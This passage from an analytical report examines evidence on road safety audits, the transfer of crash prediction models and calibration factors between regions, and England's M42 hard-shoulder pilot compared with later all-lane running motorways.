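| Ninth Street, New Jersey | 19 | 22.8 | 0.74 (0.28) | 0.20 to 1.29 |

(The two Florida rows match by coincidence. They come from different roads and different methods.)

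All five factors are below 1, but only the Arizona range excludes 1, and the Arizona estimate has problems. Crashes on Bullhead Parkway rose for three years, then fell in 2007 before the city had changed anything, which looks like regression to the mean. Nabors and colleagues therefore left those three years out, and the estimated fall dropped from 66% to 54%. The comparison road was also a poor match. It had two lanes, a speed limit of 65 miles per hour and fewer than 4,000 vehicles a day, while Bullhead Parkway had four lanes, a limit of 50 miles per hour and about 13,000 vehicles a day. Crashes rose on the comparison road, which raised the number expected on Bullhead Parkway. Without the comparison road, the estimated fall is 39%. Some of the arithmetic must also be wrong, because in one version of the analysis the expected number of injury crashes is 103, but the expected number of crashes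 of all kinds is only 71.

Tennessee spent $35,000 on an audit of State Route 101 and on signs, road markings and tree removal. Nabors and colleagues calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 51 to 1. This ratio depends on about 19 fewer crashes than expected over three years. Chance could easily produce that difference, and state officials had not noticed any reduction. The expected number came from a model based on roads with at most 10,366 vehicles a day, but State Route 101 carried more. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle rose from 26% to 45%, although the new curve signs and wide edge lines should have been most effective at keeping vehicles on the road.

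The measured effect of an audit can depend on how much of the road the evaluators count, as it did on Collier Boulevard. After the audit, the county banned a left turn out of 25th Avenue, so drivers had to turn right and make a U-turn at the next junction, Golden Gate Parkway. There were 20 crashes at 25th Avenue, compared with the 45 the evaluators expected, and 97 at Golden Gate Parkway, compared with an expected 84. The increase at Golden Gate Parkway could be chance, but it would also be expected if some of the danger had moved with the traffic. Across both junctions, crashes were 11% below expectation, but injury crashes were slightly above it.

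Quick evaluations can mislead. A preliminary study in New Jersey concluded that new signals at Ninth Street and West Avenue had halved crashes there. Nabors and colleagues analysed the street's signalised junctions twice, with and without Ninth and West. The difference between the two results implies 14 crashes at that junction, compared with about 7 expected under their method.

Immokalee Road is the only one of the five that tests a pre-deployment review. The recorded crash rate there went up, with 7% more crashes than expected after adjusting only for traffic and the length of the two periods. But the county had also widened the road from four lanes to six. Nabors and colleagues raised the expected number of crashes by 14% to account for the widening, using factors from a national manual (1.10 for the fifth lane and 1.04 for the sixth). They raised it another 5% because crashes were trending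 upward on comparison roads. After both adjustments, there were 10.8% fewer crashes than expected.

These adjustments are reasonable in principle, since wider roads often have more crashes. But the standard error in the table, 0.13, leaves out the uncertainty in the widening factors. Including that uncertainty would raise it to about 0.17. So the evidence about the one design-stage audit depends on crash modification factors that other researchers measured on other roads.

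FHWA has presented these results more confidently. Its RSA Newsletter described the study as the first formal measurement of the benefits of audits, with reductions of 10 to 50 percent. An FHWA leaflet cites the same study for a "10-60%" reduction in total crashes. That range is the spread of five estimates, four of them compatible with no effect, from projects that qualified because somebody had acted on the audit findings. A road agency that read the leaflet could reasonably mistake it for the range to expect from its next audit.

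### Crashes compared with a model's prediction

Because a new freeway has no earlier crash record, Lougheed (2016), in *Road safety audits*, a University of New Brunswick thesis, compared collisions on three large, mostly rural freeway projects with the number predicted. Auditors had been involved in the projects from design until after opening. The New Brunswick projects had about 15% fewer collisions than predicted, or 0.12 fewer per kilometre per year. Lougheed attributed this to the audits and estimated that the savings were worth about 55 times what the audits cost, or 20 times on the most cautious assumptions.

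The two figures imply a prediction of about 0.80 collisions per kilometre per year and an actual rate of about 0.68. The gap between them has two possible sources, which multiply together:

observed / predicted = A × C.

A is the effect of auditing. C is the collision rate on similar unaudited freeways in the province, divided by the rate that the model predicts for them. If the model is exactly right for New Brunswick, C is 1 and audits reduce collisions by 15%. If unaudited freeways there would also have had 0.68 collisions per kilometre, C is 0.85, A is 1 and the audits had no effect. If C is 0.75, audited freeways had 13% more collisions than similar unaudited ones would have had. If C is 1.1, audits reduced collisions by 23%.

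An error of 15% in C would not be unusual for a prediction model used outside the area its data came from, so engineers calibrate such models locally. Here the calibration has to use unaudited freeways of a similar age and standard, because including audited ones would absorb part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. A province that audits all its new freeways may have no suitable unaudited ones.

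There is some reason to doubt that collisions in New Brunswick are generally below what a model would predict. *Auditor General reports on highway safety in New Brunswick* cites a report that the province has the highest highway death rate per head in Canada. But deaths per head depend on how far people drive and on the state of older roads, so they are weak evidence about C for new freeways.

The people who study audits in Canada are often auditors themselves. Eric Hildebrand, who supervised Lougheed, has audited several large freeways. He also co-edited the UNB Transportation Group's *Road Safety Audit Guidelines* (1999), which the developer of a New Brunswick freeway sponsored. This overlap is common in a small field and does not make the 15% wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent evaluation.

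### Acting on findings and passing an audit

The Surrey and New Brunswick studies examine whether roads are safer when auditors have been involved, while Nabors and colleagues examine whether roads are safer after the authority does what auditors recommend. Both are forms of the improvement claim. None of these researchers tested the prediction claim by comparing the safety of roads where auditors found many problems and roads where they found few.

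Austroads' *Evaluation of the Proposed Actions Emanating from Road Safety Audits* (2002) is even more clearly about improvement. The Australian and New Zealand road agencies assessed the recommendations from design-stage audits and the proposed actions from audits of existing roads, and judged the process cost-effective. Tay and colleagues objected that evaluations of this kind look at individual recommendations and miss the effect of the audit as a whole. A road authority has to decide whether to pay for an audit before it knows what the auditors will recommend, so their objection is sound. But evaluating whole audits would give a better estimate of improvement, and the authority would still not know what to conclude from an audit that found no problems.

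None of these studies estimated how often auditors raise a serious problem in layouts that turn out to have high crash rates, or how often they do so in layouts that turn out to be fine. Calculating how much a clean report lowers the chance that a layout is dangerous requires both rates. Suppose that 20 of 100 layouts will have high crash rates, and that auditors raise a serious problem in 14 of those 20 and in 24 of the other 80. The remaining 62 layouts get a clean report, and 6 of them are dangerous, so a clean report lowers the chance of a dangerous layout from 20% to about 10%.

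Large projects may rarely get a clean report. In *Road Safety Audits*, Hildebrand, Morrall and colleagues (2012) collected the findings from audits just before opening on four Canadian freeway projects and counted 572 problems, an average of 143 per project. More than half concerned signs, and nearly half of those were requests for an additional sign. Such a freeway passes because the developer has dealt with a long list of findings. The number of findings would also be a poor measure of danger, since a request for a second stop sign and a misplaced crash barrier each count as one.

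Some audit records could support a proper test of whether audits predict crashes. The auditors of Ninth Street made 53 suggestions and ranked them by expected safety benefit, with 33 in the highest class. The authorities could carry out 15 within a year and left the other 38 for longer-term plans. With enough streets like this, a researcher could check whether crashes were more common where highly ranked problems remained than where only minor ones did. Ninth Street alone, with 19 crashes in the year after the changes, provides far too little data. British Columbia could supply more cases, because a private developer there needs the province's written approval to reject an auditor's recommendation, and these approvals identify hazards that auditors predicted but nobody removed.

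The test could still underestimate how well auditors predict danger, because developers probably reject the recommendations they find least convincing. If developers are good judges, the problems left unfixed would be the least dangerous ones.

### Whether two teams find the same problems

A clean report is worth less if another team would have found several problems in the same drawings. Collier Boulevard is one of the few places where two teams' findings could be compared, because the county sent two teams of four or five people to the same junctions over the same two days. The teams wrote separate reports, which the consultant merged. Where one team felt more strongly about a problem, the consultant named that team in the merged report. The county's staff later decided that one team would have been enough to reach the same conclusions.

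This is mildly reassuring, but it is an impression, not a count. A count of the problems both teams found could also be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose team A lists 20 problems and team B lists 15, with 10 in common. Team A found two thirds of the problems on B's list. If it found two thirds of all the problems, there were 30 in total. The teams listed 25 between them, so both missed about 5.

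The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. A missing stop sign is obvious to both teams, but neither may notice that the low sun hides a signal in October. Obvious problems increase the overlap and make both teams look more thorough than they are. Giving auditors the same training would have the same effect.

Hildebrand and colleagues found a similar mix of problems on all four freeways, with signs ranking first on each. This could mean that auditors judge consistently, but it could equally mean that similar contractors make similar mistakes or that the same few auditors look for the same things. Having two teams audit the same road would separate these explanations better than having one team audit each of four roads.

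### Whether an audit is a forecast

Auditors reply to most of this by saying they never claimed to predict anything. Hildebrand and colleagues write that an audit team cannot be "guarantors of safety". Before a new freeway opened, some Canadian authorities had asked auditors to certify in a letter that it was safe. Hildebrand and colleagues call this impossible because every road carries some risk.

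The reply is a fair defence of auditors and agrees with the British and Irish rules on certification, but official bodies have promised more from audits. In *Road Safety Audit and Safety Impact Assessment* (1997), the European Transport Safety Council defined an audit as an assessment of a design's "accident potential and likely safety performance". In a British standard that has since been superseded, Standards for Highways (2003) hoped that monitoring audited schemes would lead to designs that rarely needed safety changes after opening. That aim could be tested by counting those changes.

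Hildebrand and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. Before Highway 407 in Toronto opened in 1997, the provincial police raised several concerns about it, and a panel of engineers found that no organisation had taken on the role of "guardian of public safety". Hildebrand and colleagues say audits fill this gap by giving the role to the audit team. They also report that auditors often have to sign off a project before traffic can use it. Developers who need that signature, and members of the public who hear about it, will naturally take it as a judgement that the road is safe enough.

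Highway authorities that want a forecast can use another procedure, the road safety impact assessment. According to PIARC's *Proactive Identification*, it compares the safety effects of different options at the planning stage, so that planners can include them in a cost-benefit analysis. It estimates how many crashes each option would bring, which is much closer to what a second town needs to know. The audit comes later, when auditors look for faults in the option the authority has chosen.

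Many of those faults would not exist in the second town. On State Route 101, the Tennessee auditors recommended moving a stop line, cutting down trees and relocating a "Beach & Marina" sign at one spot with poor visibility. By the time of the evaluation, the state's engineers thought that some signs might have been moved again and that the vegetation had grown back. Another county could learn nothing about its own trees from those findings. It might learn something from the auditors' other recommendation, to put chevron signs on a sharp curve, because many counties have sharp curves and researchers have measured the effect of chevrons on many of them.

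## Statistical studies of crash effects carried between places

The standard way to reuse such measurements elsewhere is to take a crash prediction model from one region, apply crash modification factors for the road being studied, and adjust the result to local crash counts. The best-known models are in the *Highway Safety Manual*, which the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials published in 2010. Researchers have tested them in many American states and in other countries, including Canada, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Brazil.

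### From a base model to a local prediction

La Torre, Domenichini and colleagues (2016), in *Development of a transnational accident prediction model*, give the usual formula as

N = N_base × (CMF₁ × CMF₂ × … × CMF_m) × C.

The number of crashes to expect at a site, N, is the base model's prediction for a road with standard features, N_base, multiplied by a crash modification factor (CMF) for each feature that differs from the standard and by a local calibration factor, C. To find C, engineers divide the crashes observed on a sample of local roads by the crashes the formula predicts for those roads without C.

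Sacchi, Persaud and Bassani (2012), in *Assessing International Transferability of the Highway Safety Manual Crash Prediction Algorithm*, applied the manual's model for two-lane rural roads in the Italian province of Turin. For a standard road, which is straight and has five driveways per mile, the model multiplies daily traffic by length in miles, 365 × 10⁻⁶ and e^(−0.312). The prediction for a mile of this road with 10,000 vehicles a day is 2.67 crashes a year. Factors of 1.1 for roadside obstacles and 1.2 for extra driveways would raise it to 3.53. Under the manual's default, 32% of these crashes injure or kill someone, or 1.13 a year. In Turin, the calibration factor (the ratio of observed to predicted crashes) was 0.44, which would lower this figure to 0.50.

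That one number has to cover a great deal. La Torre and colleagues list climate, wild animals, drivers' attitudes, compliance with the rules, the types of vehicle, road standards and the way police report crashes. C can make the total right while the predictions for particular roads stay badly wrong, as in this invented case:

| | Predicted | Observed | Prediction after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
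| First group of roads | 50 | 120 | 75 |
| Second group of roads | 50 | 30 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 150 |

Here C is 150 / 100 = 1.5. The calibrated total is exactly right, but 75 is far too low for the first group and far too high for the second. Calibration changes the two errors from 70 and 20 to 45 and 45, so the average error stays at 45.

Calibration also does not correct the estimated effect of a layout. If a layout has a factor of 0.8, the model predicts N_base × 0.8 × C crashes with it and N_base × C without it, where C is the calibration factor. C cancels when the two are compared, so the predicted fall is 20% wherever the layout is used. C does change the number of crashes prevented. At a site with 10 predicted crashes before calibration, the layout would prevent 2 if C were 1 but only 0.88 if C were 0.44, which could decide whether it is worth its cost. But if the layout's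 true local factor is 1.1, even a perfectly calibrated model will predict a 20% fall in crashes when the layout actually increases them by 10%.

### The American models abroad

Published values of C vary widely. A value above 1 means the roads had more crashes than the manual predicted. Farid, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Transferability of Safety Performance Functions*, and Sacchi and colleagues collected some of the values in the table from earlier work. The figures for Scotland and Italy's national roads are from *Transferred Versus Local Safety Performance Functions*, by Intini, Berloco and colleagues.

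| Place | Roads | Crashes counted | C | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Rural divided multilane | All | 0.98 | Farid and colleagues |
| North Carolina | Rural divided multilane | All | 0.97 | Farid and colleagues |
| Oregon | Rural divided multilane | All | 0.78 | Farid and colleagues |
| Oregon | Two-lane rural | All | 0.74 | Sacchi and colleagues |
| Oregon | Two-lane rural | Fatal and injury | 1.15 | Sacchi and colleagues |
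| Ontario | Two-lane rural | Fatal and injury | 0.74 | Sacchi and colleagues |
| Turin | Two-lane rural | Fatal and injury | 0.44 | Sacchi and colleagues |
| Italy, national roads | Two-lane rural | Fatal and injury | 1.44 | Intini and colleagues |
| Scotland | Two-lane rural | Fatal and injury | 0.71 | Intini and colleagues |
| Riyadh | Urban divided multilane | Fatal and injury | 0.31 | Farid and colleagues |

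Some of this variation has little to do with safety. Oregon's two-lane roads had fewer total crashes than predicted but more injury crashes. Oregon's crashes might be unusually severe, or the state's records might omit more of the minor ones.

The two Italian figures differ by a factor of more than three, though they come from the same manual and the same type of road. A large part of the gap comes from how the studies define an injury crash. American records grade injuries by severity, and researchers abroad have to decide which grades match their own data. Intini and colleagues assumed that Italian records leave out "possible" injuries, so they compared them with about 18% of the crashes the manual predicts. Sacchi and colleagues used the full 32%, which includes possible injuries. With 32%, the national figure of 1.44 would be about 0.81. Intini and colleagues did use 32% for Scotland,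 so most of the apparent difference between Italy and Scotland also depends on this choice. Their choice for Italy may well be correct, but a town that borrows a published C without checking the definition behind it could be wrong by a factor of 1.8, even if drivers behave the same in both places.

Sacchi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the model had failed in Turin. They studied 242 road segments totalling 115 kilometres, where the manual predicted 439 fatal and injury crashes from 2005 to 2008 and the records showed 193. To test a crash modification factor, they set it to 1 at every site and recalculated the predictions. If the factor suits the local roads, a site where it raises the manual's prediction by 10% should have about 10% more crashes than the recalculated prediction, relative to standard sites.

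In Turin, the factor for roadside hazards, such as trees and steep banks close to the road, failed this test. The crash ratio relative to standard roadsides was 0.49 where the manual's factor was 1.1, and 0.63 where it was 1.2. The same test in Ontario gave 1.25 and 2.34, which are in the right direction, although the second figure is based on only five crashes. The factor for curves also did badly in Turin. The ratio of observed crashes to predictions made without the factor should have risen as curves got sharper, but it fell from 0.69 on moderate curves to 0.51 on sharper ones and 0.38 on very sharp ones.

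These results do not show that trees made Turin's roads safer. Drivers may slow down where the roadside looks dangerous, or such roads may differ in other ways. Sacchi and colleagues also warn that the crash numbers are small. Some of their arithmetic is unreliable too. For straight roads, they print 31 observed crashes, 136.79 predicted crashes and a ratio of 0.444, but 31 / 136.79 is 0.23. They also claim that crashes rise more steeply with traffic in Turin than in the manual, but their estimate is no evidence of a difference. The manual assumes that crashes are proportional to traffic, an exponent of 1, and they estimated 1.1 with a standard error of 0.64. Their p-value of 0.09 is about what they would get by testing whether the exponent differs from 0, when the claim requires testing whether it differs from 1.

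Intini and colleagues had better evidence that the effect of traffic varies between countries. They studied 213 kilometres of road in Italy, which had 422 fatal and injury accidents in the five years used for calibration, and 180 kilometres in Scotland, which had 101 in three years. Judging by their estimates of uncertainty, the 95% range for C is about 1.2 to 1.7 in Italy and 0.5 to 0.9 in Scotland. They then calculated C separately for quiet and busy roads.

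| | C for all roads | C for quieter roads | C for busier roads | Dividing line, vehicles a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.75 | 10,000 |
| Scotland | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 2,000 |

The Scottish results are very close to the invented example. The manual predicted about 46 accidents on the quieter roads and 96 on the busier ones, and the police recorded 55 and 46. Multiplying both predictions by 0.71 gives 33 and 68, which is 41% too low for the quieter roads and 48% too high for the busier ones. In Italy, the errors are reversed, with predictions too high for the quieter roads and too low for the busier ones.

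The local models explain this pattern. In Italy, accidents rose with traffic to the power of 1.42, whereas the manual assumes they rise in proportion to traffic. The busier Italian roads had 2.9 times as much traffic as the quieter ones, so C should be about 1.6 times as high on the busier ones. The actual ratio, 1.75 / 1.19, is 1.5. In Scotland, Intini and colleagues could not detect any rise in accidents with traffic, although a rise could easily go undetected in a sample of 101 accidents.

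The type of road edge is an even clearer warning about borrowed factors. Other things being equal, Italian roads with grass shoulders had about 25% more accidents than those with mixed ones. In Scotland, roads with grass shoulders had about a third fewer than roads with mixed or paved ones. A Scottish engineer who borrowed the Italian result would therefore pave the grass and expect fewer accidents, when the Scottish figures suggest more. But the Scottish result may not be an effect of grass at all. Of the 41 Scottish segments with grass shoulders, 31 were on the quieter roads, and the final Scottish model left traffic out. Grass may simply indicate a quiet road, just as language scores could stand in for age in Pearl and Bareinboim's example. (Sharper and more frequent bends increased accidents in both countries, so not every effect changed direction.)

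### Between American states

Ambros, Jurewicz and colleagues, in *An international review of challenges and opportunities in development and use*, report that models have been transferred successfully mainly between American states, with less good results in Canada, Italy and Korea. Even within the United States, success depends on which two states are involved.

Farid and colleagues fitted the same type of model to divided rural highways in Florida, Ohio and California, using 3,930 segments and more than 17,000 crashes. They then tried each state's model in the other two and measured the result with a transfer index:

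index = (L_borrowed − L_constant) / (L_local − L_constant).

Each L is a log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the crash counts in the new state. L_local is for the new state's own model, and L_constant is for a simple local model that ignores traffic. An index of 1 means that the borrowed model fits as well as the state's own model. An index below zero means that it fits worse than the simple model.

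| Model from | Used in Florida | Used in Ohio | Used in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 | −0.27 | 0.72 |
| Ohio | −0.37 | 1 | 0.43 |
| California | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1 |

Crash models transfer fairly well between Florida and California, though neither state's model performs nearly as well in the other state as a local one. They transfer poorly between Florida and Ohio. For crashes that killed or badly injured someone, the index was −9.7 for Florida's model in Ohio and −7.5 for Ohio's in Florida. Farid and colleagues suggest several reasons, including snow in Ohio, tourism in Florida and California, and different rules on which minor crashes drivers have to report. The reporting rules cannot explain much of the result for deaths and serious injuries.

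The researchers recommend pooling data from at least two states, because their pooled models scored close to 1. But nearly all of those high scores came from states whose own data were in the pool. Pooling helped little when the model was used in the state left out. In California, Florida's model scored 0.72 both alone and when pooled with Ohio's data. In Florida, California's model scored 0.45 both alone and when pooled with Ohio's data. In Ohio, the pooled model from the other two states scored −0.03, worse than California's alone. The fairest test of all three states together was in Washington State, where the pooled model scored 0.34. Pooling does not make a model work everywhere, but it may still protect a town from picking the worst source.

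Farid and colleagues also checked whether the manual's calibration factor made the transferred models more accurate. The table gives the average error in crashes per segment.

| Model from → used in | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Florida → Ohio | 2.33 | 1.42 |
| Florida → California | 2.91 | 2.68 |
| Ohio → Florida | 4.61 | 5.15 |
| Ohio → California | 2.47 | 2.68 |
| California → Florida | 5.98 | 5.14 |
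| California → Ohio | 2.09 | 1.42 |

Calibration improved four of the six predictions but worsened the two that used Ohio's model. So calibration can increase the typical error on a single stretch of road even when the total is right.

Farid and colleagues propose a different correction, which combines the borrowed prediction with each segment's own crash record, much as empirical Bayes does. It reduced the average error to about one crash per segment or less in all six cases, which seems too small for a forecast. Crash counts vary by chance, so even a perfect forecast would have an average squared error about as large as the average count, which was 2.0 in Ohio. The corrected predictions for Ohio had an average squared error of about 0.66, which would be almost impossible unless the same crashes were used to correct the predictions and to test them. The correction also cannot be applied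 to a newly built junction, because it has no crash record.

Farid, Abdel-Aty and Lee (2018) later studied seven states in *Transferring And Calibrating Safety Performance Functions Among Multiple States* and found that some models from Ohio, Illinois, Minnesota and California worked in any of those four states. They call this remarkable. Climate and geography don't easily explain the grouping, so an engineer would be taking a risk by guessing from a map which states can share a model.

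A model borrowed from another place can also distort the measurement of a local effect. Wang, Abdel-Aty and Lee (2016), in *Examination Of The Transferability Of Safety Performance Functions*, estimated the effect of installing traffic signals and found that the estimate could change significantly when they used models from other states. As in the New Brunswick freeway study, a model that predicts too many crashes makes a safety measure look more effective than it is, and the exaggerated factor may then enter a database that other places use.

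### Whether to build a local model instead

Ambros and colleagues recommend that each country or state develop its own models, which avoids the problem of transfer but requires a lot of data. They cite guidance that a reliable model needs about 200 road segments if the segments average five crashes each, and 1,000 if they average one. Under the manual's guidelines, calibrating a borrowed model takes much less data, namely 30 to 50 sites with a total of 100 crashes a year.

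A local model may be only slightly more accurate than a borrowed one when it is built from the small samples that many authorities have. Intini and colleagues compared the two approaches in Italy and Scotland. The borrowed model with one calibration factor had an average error of 0.62 accidents a year per segment in Italy and 0.43 in Scotland. With separate factors for quiet and busy roads, its errors were 0.59 and 0.39, while the local models had errors of 0.54 and 0.37. The differences between borrowed and local models were not statistically significant. The local models also had an advantage, because they were tested on the same roads that the researchers had used to build them. A town with a hundred recorded accidents might therefore do nearly as well by calibrating an existing model separately for quiet and busy roads as by building its own.

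This advice only partly helps a town that copies a layout. The town can use its own records to estimate how many crashes its junctions have now, but it has no records of the new layout, so it still has to use a crash modification factor estimated elsewhere.

### When a factor may be borrowed

In the International Transport Forum's *Sharing Road Safety* (2012), a working group from 18 countries, including Elvik and Hauer, set out conditions for applying a crash modification factor from one place in another. The group points out that estimates of the same measure's effect can differ because some studies are poor, with small samples or no control for regression to the mean. But even perfect studies would give different estimates if the measure works better in some circumstances than in others.

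To tell these apart, the group recommends collecting all evaluations of a measure and comparing their results across countries and years, a method called the range of replications. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. If there are only a few studies, from one or very few countries over a few years, there is no basis for judging whether the result will transfer.
2. If many countries have reported results over a long period and these do not vary systematically, transfer should be unproblematic.
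3. If the results do vary systematically, the reviewers look for the cause. When it lies mainly in the research methods, there is again no basis for a judgement.
4. When the variation comes from real differences in circumstances, the reviewers replace the single factor with a crash modification function, a formula that gives a different factor for each set of circumstances.

Such a function might assign chevron signs a larger effect on sharp curves with fast traffic than on gentle curves. Like the groups in the transport formula, it accounts for differences in effect between sites, but researchers can build it from published studies if those studies describe their sites well enough.

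In the second step, the group reasons that if a measure has had much the same effect in many countries over three or four decades, it is more reasonable to expect the same effect in the next country than a different one. That seems right, unless the next country lacks a support factor that the earlier ones shared. Publication bias is another danger, as the group acknowledges. If researchers publish only the successes, the results will look more consistent than they are. The group considers the method useful for long-established measures such as road lighting, guard rails, traffic signals, speed limits and seat belts, but new designs would usually fail at the first step.

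The European PRACT project, funded by the authorities of Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, tried to turn these ideas into a procedure for road authorities. La Torre and colleagues, who ran it, start from the view that no single model with one set of factors could be valid for all of Europe, but that most authorities lack the data and experience to develop their own. They add that an authority relying only on its own past crashes could never assess a new technology.

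The project reviewed 92 types of measure and found 1,577 factors or functions for them. It planned for an authority to check one of these either by comparing its own roads with the conditions in the original study, such as the range of traffic and curvature, or by testing the factor on a sample of local roads that already have the measure. If neither check was possible, or if the factor failed, the authority would combine several existing factors into a more reliable estimate. However, if those factors do not suit the local roads, their average may not either.

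The second check is stronger, but the first town in a country to try a layout cannot use it. The first check is possible only if the original researchers recorded the right conditions, so the International Transport Forum group asks researchers to describe the measure, the safety problem and the road environment, and to report the standard error and the results by severity.

PRACT also asked road authorities which effects they thought would transfer to their own countries. For motorways, 75% of those who answered rated the transferability of rumble strips as high, compared with 64% for curvature, 50% for work zones and 40% for the effect of traffic. These are opinions, and the whole questionnaire received only 23 responses, but the order is plausible. A rumble strip wakes or warns a driver through noise and vibration, which should work on most people in most cars.

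### Roundabouts and cyclists

Injury crashes have generally fallen in countries that adopted roundabouts, but this overall result can hide increases for some road users. Researchers in Denmark and Flanders, where many people cycle, found more crashes involving cyclists after junctions became roundabouts.

Both findings can be correct because the overall factor depends on the mix of crashes, as it did for the invented junction layout. For every country, the table uses assumed factors of 0.5 for injury crashes without a cyclist and 1.3 for those with one.

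| Share of expected injury crashes that involve a cyclist | Overall factor |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.70 |
| 62.5% | 1.00 |

Studies from the countries in the first four rows would all report a fall of at least 30% in total injury crashes, even though cyclists would be worse off in each country. Reviewers might reasonably decide that the result was consistent enough to transfer. They would be right about the total, which would rise only if cyclists accounted for more than 62.5% of injury crashes. But they would notice the harm to cyclists only if the studies reported crashes with cyclists separately.

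Few single studies could measure the effect on cycle crashes with any precision. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 30% rise takes about 200 expected cycle crashes in the period before the change. If each junction has one injury crash with a cyclist every two years, a study would need 100 junctions with four years of records before the change and four years after it. A country with few cyclists might never have enough cases, and its researchers would report only the fall in total crashes.

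The cycle factor probably also depends on the roundabout's layout. If cyclists ride in a lane around the outer edge, drivers who are leaving cut across the path of cyclists who are staying on. A separate cycle track moves this conflict to a crossing on each arm, where the risk depends largely on who has to give way and whether drivers do. The number of lanes and the sharpness of the turn affect drivers' speed at the crossing. A town with many cyclists would therefore need a factor from roundabouts with the same cycle layout and similar speeds, or a crash modification function that includes both.

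### From rich countries to poorer ones

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Of the 18 countries in the International Transport Forum's working group, only Mexico was not high-income. Ambros and colleagues found material mainly from Europe, Australia, New Zealand and North America. Their review left out models specifically for pedestrians and cyclists, which matter more where much of the traffic is on foot or on two wheels.

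Demand for borrowed methods may be greatest where there is the least evidence. Cunto, Sobreira and Ferreira (2015), in *Assessing the transferability of the highway safety manual predictive method*, tested the American manual on urban roads in Fortaleza, Brazil. They observe that using the manual is becoming standard practice, particularly in regions that need to act urgently because years of low investment in safety have left them with persistently high crash numbers. Their reasons for testing it before use include crash records, law enforcement and driving behaviour. Mendes (2023), in *Assessing the transferability of the Highway Safety Manual crash prediction model*, examined the same question for Brazil's divided rural highways.

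Crash records can mislead even an authority that calibrates carefully. In Riyadh, the manual predicted more than three times as many fatal and injury crashes as the records contained. The resulting calibration factor of 0.31 does not by itself show whether the roads were much safer than American ones, many crashes never reached the records, or the model was wrong for those roads. An authority that assumed the roads were safer could spend too little on dangerous roads.

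Incomplete records can also change the apparent effect of a design. Suppose a junction would have 60 injury crashes between cars and 40 involving a motorcycle over some years, and a new layout reduces the car crashes by 30% but increases the motorcycle crashes by 30%. The true total falls by 6%, from 100 to 94. If the police record 80% of the car crashes and 25% of the motorcycle crashes, the recorded total falls by about 20%, from 58 to about 47. No calibration factor would reveal this error, because the police miss the same share of each kind of crash before and after the change.

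C also doesn't account for how a design enforces compliance. It can reflect only the average effect of drivers' compliance on existing roads, so it would be the same for a raised kerb, which forces drivers to slow down, as for a painted crossing, which relies on them to stop.

PIARC's list of issues for audits in low- and middle-income countries emphasizes traffic mix and drivers' compliance, and covers many of the same conditions. An auditor who visits the junction can watch motorcycles filtering between cars or pedestrians walking in the road, and can object to a layout that is not designed for them. The auditor cannot supply a crash modification factor this way, but may show that the borrowed one came from places without those road users. The authority could then build the layout at a few junctions and count injuries by type of road user, using both hospital and police records, before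 it copies the design across a city.

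## A pilot and its roll-out: English motorways without a hard shoulder

England's motorway authority (first the Highways Agency, then Highways England, now National Highways) wanted more traffic lanes without widening its roads. On one stretch of motorway, it tried a new design that made an extra lane from the hard shoulder, the strip beside the traffic where drivers can stop if they break down. It counted the injuries and later built a cheaper version elsewhere.

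### The M42 pilot

In September 2006, the authority began opening the hard shoulder of the M42 near Birmingham as a fourth lane at busy times. Signs displayed compulsory speed limits that varied with the traffic. Drivers in trouble could stop in refuges, which were bays beside the road about every 500 metres. At quiet times, operators closed the lane and it became a hard shoulder again.

Highways Consultancy Group's *M42 MM Monitoring and Evaluation, Three Year Safety Review* (2011) compared the first 36 months with two earlier periods. The first had no variable speed limits. In the second, which had only six months of data, variable limits applied but the hard shoulder stayed closed to traffic.

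| | No variable limits | Variable limits, three lanes | Variable limits, fourth lane at busy times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury accidents per month | 5.08 | 3.17 | 2.25 |
| Injury accidents per hundred million vehicle miles | 11.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal or serious | 16% | 16% | 7% |

On the M42, the number of people killed or seriously injured fell from 1.15 a month before the variable speed limits to 0.19 a month with the fourth lane. Regression to the mean probably explains little of the improvement, because the road's original accident rate was close to the national motorway average of 10.7.

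About three quarters of the fall in the accident rate came before any traffic used the hard shoulder, when the motorway still had three lanes. This suggests that the speed limits caused most of the fall. But the six months included only about 19 accidents, and Highways Consultancy Group warned that they might not be representative.

Of the 81 injury accidents in the final period, 22 happened while the hard shoulder was open to traffic, and none of those was fatal or serious. This is encouraging, but with so few accidents the true share of fatal and serious ones could still have been as high as 13%.

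A later assessment, National Highways' *Smart motorways* (2023), used five years of data from before the change and five from after, and estimated the expected rate without the scheme from trends on other motorways in the region. It found that the M42's injury-collision rate fell from 12.95 to 6.99 per hundred million vehicle miles, compared with an expected 10.77 without the scheme. The rate was therefore 35% lower than expected, a much smaller reduction than the 59% in the first review but still large.

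### The design that went into wider use

By 2009, the government was preparing regulations to extend part-time use of the hard shoulder to other motorways around Birmingham. In April 2014, the authority opened the first sections of a different design, all-lane running, on the M25 around London. According to Highways England's *Smart motorways all lane running GD04 assessment report* (2015), the aim was to use less infrastructure and save a significant amount of money without any loss of safety.

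| | M42 pilot | All-lane running |
|---|---|---|
| Hard shoulder | Open to traffic at busy times only | A traffic lane at all hours |
| Refuges | About every 500 metres | At most 2,500 metres apart, and a service area or exit slip road can count as one |
| Stopping place at quiet times | Hard shoulder or refuge | Refuge, or the verge in some places |
| Highest limit with all lanes open | 60 miles per hour | National limit, unless signs show a lower one |
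| Operators' task | Open and close the fourth lane | No daily opening and closing |
| Variable compulsory speed limits | Yes | Yes |

A car that loses power at a random point is, on average, 250 metres from the next refuge if refuges are 500 metres apart, and 1,250 metres away if they are 2,500 metres apart.

Quiet hours matter even more than the spacing. The M42 pilot closed the hard shoulder to traffic at those times, so it provided no evidence about how safe a road without one is in fast, light traffic. Yet in the national records that Highways England used, 66% of injury accidents involving a vehicle parked in a traffic lane happened outside peak hours. In congestion, following drivers are more likely to notice a stopped vehicle, and a queue soon forms behind it. The pilot therefore had the same weakness as the invented vehicle trial with only 15 night runs.

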